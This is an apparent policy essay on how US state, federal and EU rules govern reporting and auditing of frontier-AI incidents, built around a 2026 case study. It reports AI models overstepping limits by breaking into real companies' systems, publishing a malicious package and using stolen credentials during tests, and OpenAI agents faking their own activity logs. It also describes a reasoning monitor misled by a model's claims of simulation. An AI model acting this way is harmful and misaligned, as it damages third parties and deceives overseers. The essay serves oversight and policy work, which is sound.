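Some companies try to keep bad findings out of court by having their lawyers commission the review. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have wanted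 a similar report anyway.

A developer would find it even harder to claim this protection for an audit that a statute requires every year. The Illinois public-records exemption for an auditor's working papers doesn't clearly stop an injured person from demanding them in a lawsuit. A company can still ask its lawyers for separate, confidential advice about an audit's findings. After its 2013 data breach, Target ran one investigation for its lawyers and another for ordinary business purposes, and a court protected most of the lawyers' documents. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the company doesn't send every embarrassing question to the lawyers.

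### Should a clean audit protect a developer?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions. Ohio, for example, gives businesses a defense in some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defense in personal-injury cases if a private body had certified their models. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would protect assessors, not developers.

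The best argument for a safe harbor is that it would reward companies for inviting scrutiny. If an honest report were less likely to lead to a lawsuit against the company, a developer might commission a deeper audit, and its engineers might speak more freely. The developer would also know in advance what the law required, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. Brundage and colleagues include clear liability rules among the five conditions for achieving their plan, though clear rules don't have to be lenient.

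A narrow audit could give a developer protection that is too broad. If a clean report on biological weapons blocked a claim over a teenager's death, the family would lose its remedy for a risk that no auditor had examined. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Facebook received a favorable assessment in 2017, more than a year after it learned about Cambridge Analytica, and could have presented that assessment as grounds for protection.

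A general safe harbor therefore seems premature while auditors have no agreed standard for adequate safeguards. A limited one could work better. It could cover only the risks the auditor tested, require at least AAL-2, and expire with the auditor's findings. A developer would lose it by misleading the auditor or ignoring a serious recommendation. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties without blocking claims. For instance, a court might halve a $10 million penalty for a developer that had promptly fixed everything its auditor found, but still order full compensation for the people it had harmed.

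## One incident, many duties: how the obligations combine

One event can trigger several of these laws or almost none. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic may well have been required to report this to the European Union, but apparently not to any US government body.

### What happened

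In each test, Anthropic told Claude to break into a simulated network, find a hidden piece of information, and expect no internet access. But the test machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models then did:

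- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

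Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had found all three by the next day, began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

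Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything. The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 was separate, since the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

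### Was it a critical safety incident?

California's SB 53 was in force throughout. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

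The Claude incidents don't seem to fit any of these. Anthropic reported no injuries, the damage was far below $1 billion, nobody took the weights, and the models hid nothing. The test setting probably isn't what excludes them, because according to Kodama and Chen, the law exempts deceptive behavior only in evaluations designed to elicit it, and these tests measured hacking.

State officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on August 10, transcribed by CalMatters, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were voluntary under existing law. The attack on Hugging Face was a closer case because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which appears to fit the fourth category. But Mission Local reports that the state decided this attack did not meet the threshold either.

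A single injury is enough for a loss of control to count. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, but that is the test for catastrophic risk. The Claude incidents didn't meet the lower bar of one injury. This gap in coverage is partly deliberate. One of the 2025 amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

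The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement from the first and third categories, so loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An OpenAI witness told the California hearing that the company considers, among other things, whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. Anthropic could argue that Claude never stopped working on its assigned task. It would have more trouble arguing that humans could contain Claude, since the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and Anthropic discovered them only months later.

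A simpler rule would require a developer to report any incident in which its model gains unauthorized access to someone else's system. It would cover all four Claude incidents, but not cases where a model only probes the limits of its own test environment.

When Anthropic made its first disclosure, New York's duties hadn't begun and Illinois's law was only weeks old. Both laws' definitions are close to California's, so they probably wouldn't have required a report even if they had been fully in force.

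The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, and the Mythos 5 incident looks like such a breach. Anthropic could argue that the Code's incident rules don't cover a model still in testing, a question that remains unsettled. If the rules do cover such a model, the five-day deadline would have expired around July 29, a day before the public announcement. The Commission couldn't yet impose fines, but the underlying duty in the AI Act already applied.

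### Who must hear about an incident, and when

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Recipient | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
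| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | State emergency management agency | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025, with Commission enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours |
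| FRONTIER Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Proposed | Law enforcement | 24 hours |
| Critical-infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA) | Applies once a final rule takes effect | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| US securities rules | In force for listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material |

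Unlike the others, the last two rules mainly concern attacks on a company's own systems. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 but left the details to CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Under this law, the company that Claude broke into, rather than Anthropic, would report the attack if the company was in a covered industry and the intrusion was serious enough. If the company hadn't noticed the attack, it would have nothing to report until Anthropic told it.

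Similarly, the securities rule depends on whether someone has compromised the listed company's systems or data. Anthropic was still private in July, but even a listed developer might not have to file when its model attacks someone else. It might have to disclose the incident for other reasons, such as the requirement that a prospectus describe the risks that matter to investors. If the stolen rows contained personal data, the victim might also have to notify its customers under state or European privacy law.

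### The same facts, five times

A more harmful incident would produce a great deal of paperwork. Imagine that all the enacted frontier laws are in force, and that a developer learns at noon on March 1, 2028, that its model escaped from a test and disabled patient records at hospitals in New York and Dublin. Patients in both cities have suffered injuries, and the model is still active. The developer's schedule might look like this:

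| Due by | Report |
| --- | --- |
| March 2 | Warning to police or another authority about imminent danger |
| March 3 | EU report on critical infrastructure |
| March 4 | New York and Illinois reports |
| March 6 | EU report on the cybersecurity breach, if the first didn't cover it |
| March 16 | California report, and EU report on harm to health if still needed |

The EU would then expect updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The first few reports would repeat many of the same facts, and the people best able to write them would also be trying to stop the model.

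Some of this repetition is worth the trouble. Police need to know about immediate danger, while the AI Office wants to know why the safeguards failed, which nobody could properly explain by March 3. Anthropic's revised explanation shows why early reports should stick to facts. A developer can say within 72 hours which systems its model entered, but it should take longer to say why, and regulators should expect corrections. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their reports.

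### What an agency or auditor could add

Reports take days, audits take months, and lawsuits can take years. If an agency thought other companies had the same problem, it would probably issue an advisory soon after the first reports. The Claude incidents were a good candidate for one, because all four happened in tests from one supplier that might also work for other developers. CISA could have advised every developer to check its test machines for open internet connections. That advice wouldn't be binding, but it could count against a developer that ignored it and had a similar incident in October.

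California took a smaller step. Snow said his office had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for responding to future reports.

An annual auditor would start with the developer's promises. Anthropic says its SB 53 compliance framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks. The auditor could ask whether the framework required isolated tests, who was supposed to confirm that Irregular's machines were offline, and whether anyone read the logs. Anthropic has written that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have helped prevent the incidents. If Anthropic never promised either in the framework, it might still pass a compliance audit.

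Ordinary audit sampling would be a poor way to find such incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six involved an intrusion. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would need to read about 15,000 for a 50 percent chance. It would be better to test the developer's own search. For example, the auditor could plant 50 artificial transcripts containing signs of internet access and count how many the search finds. Anthropic's first search might have failed that test, since it missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident.

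An auditor should test the monitors as well. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behavior reliably. An auditor who only confirmed that the company had monitoring would not have found this difference.

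A voluntary investigation can start sooner than a yearly audit. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation were narrower. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

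### When it becomes a matter for the courts

The incidents would become a consumer protection matter if Anthropic had misled customers about something important to them. An advertisement claiming that all dangerous tests ran in sealed environments could qualify. The July explanation is a weaker basis for a case, because Anthropic said it reflected the company's understanding at the time and revised it within six weeks. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had kept repeating the explanation to customers after its own researchers had rejected it.

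The affected organizations have a more direct complaint, but it doesn't fit neatly under the main federal computer-crime statute. That law lets some victims sue, but it concerns people who *intentionally* enter a system without permission, and Anthropic could say that nobody there intended Claude to enter a real one. Negligence is a more natural claim, and the victims' lawyers would probably quote Anthropic's own list of precautions that might have prevented the intrusions. That risk gives companies a reason to be less candid about future incidents. California reduces it a little by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but doesn't clearly protect the reports in a lawsuit.

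### Incidents that nobody has to report

The biggest gap is that reporting deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never checks its logs would never miss one. Anthropic found the January intrusion about seven months after it happened, yet it could have reported on time even under a 72-hour rule. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to search the records of high-risk tests within, say, 30 days. Anthropic's later search suggests this is feasible. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Since a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer, people should check a sample of the transcripts the reviewer clears.

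None of the frontier laws appears to require a developer to warn the organizations its model has attacked. Anthropic began notifying the affected organizations three days after identifying the incidents and had notified all of them by September. A less responsible company could report to a regulator in confidence and leave the victims using passwords that had been stolen. A duty to warn victims would be easy to add and might be the most useful addition.

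Testing companies also fall outside these laws unless they train frontier models themselves. If Irregular had discovered the open connection first, it would have had no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, though its contract might have required it to tell Anthropic. SB 53 covers only incidents involving frontier models. An Anthropic witness told the California hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested reconsidering the threshold. There is a good reason to do so, since a system that can break into a company is worth reporting even if it cost less to train than a frontier model.

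Near misses are a harder problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. This definition is better for learning, because a model that almost escapes can reveal the same weakness as one that does. But if developers had to report every odd result from hundreds of thousands of test runs, officials might overlook the serious ones. Ziosi and co-authors include how to sort through incident information among the early choices California has to make.

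OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### One channel for reports

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would create a single federal channel that developers and members of the public could use to report incidents. The under secretary would have to read every developer's report, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary that omits company names.

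This would remove much of the duplication within the United States, although the bill would do so partly by overriding state rules. Another version would keep the state duties but let developers satisfy them with one form, which would ask for everything any participating state needs and go to all of them at once. California could begin without waiting for Congress, because its law already allows officials to share reports with the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

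A shared form would have to meet the shortest deadline, which would effectively cut California's 15 days to 72 hours. That seems acceptable if the first report can be brief. Security is a bigger concern, since one database would contain descriptions of how every developer's safeguards had failed. The EU would probably keep its own reporting process, but it could accept the same basic facts and ask for the root-cause analysis later.

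Reports filed through a single channel must still reach more than one authority. If a federal office receives a report and does nothing, a state attorney general should still be able to act on it.

### One audit for several governments

Mutual recognition would let one government accept an audit carried out for another. There is little to recognize yet, because the only yearly audit mandate, in Illinois, hasn't started.

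Auditors could share evidence more easily than conclusions. One auditor could establish whether a test machine had an internet connection on April 10, and several governments could use that finding, but whether the connection broke the law depends on each statute. An Illinois audit also couldn't replace an outside evaluation under the EU Code, because that evaluation tests the model itself.

Sharing an audit also removes the chance for a second auditor to catch what the first missed. If two auditors each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. If the second government accepts the first audit instead of requiring its own, the chance of missing the flaw stays at 30 percent. Real auditors often share methods and blind spots, so a second audit would probably help less than this, but it would still help.

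As a sensible compromise, governments could accept one another's routine evidence, such as access logs and training records, and let a second auditor spend its time on the hardest judgments. Each government should also keep the right to order a new examination after a serious incident. Otherwise, a clean report from January could hinder the investigation of a July intrusion.
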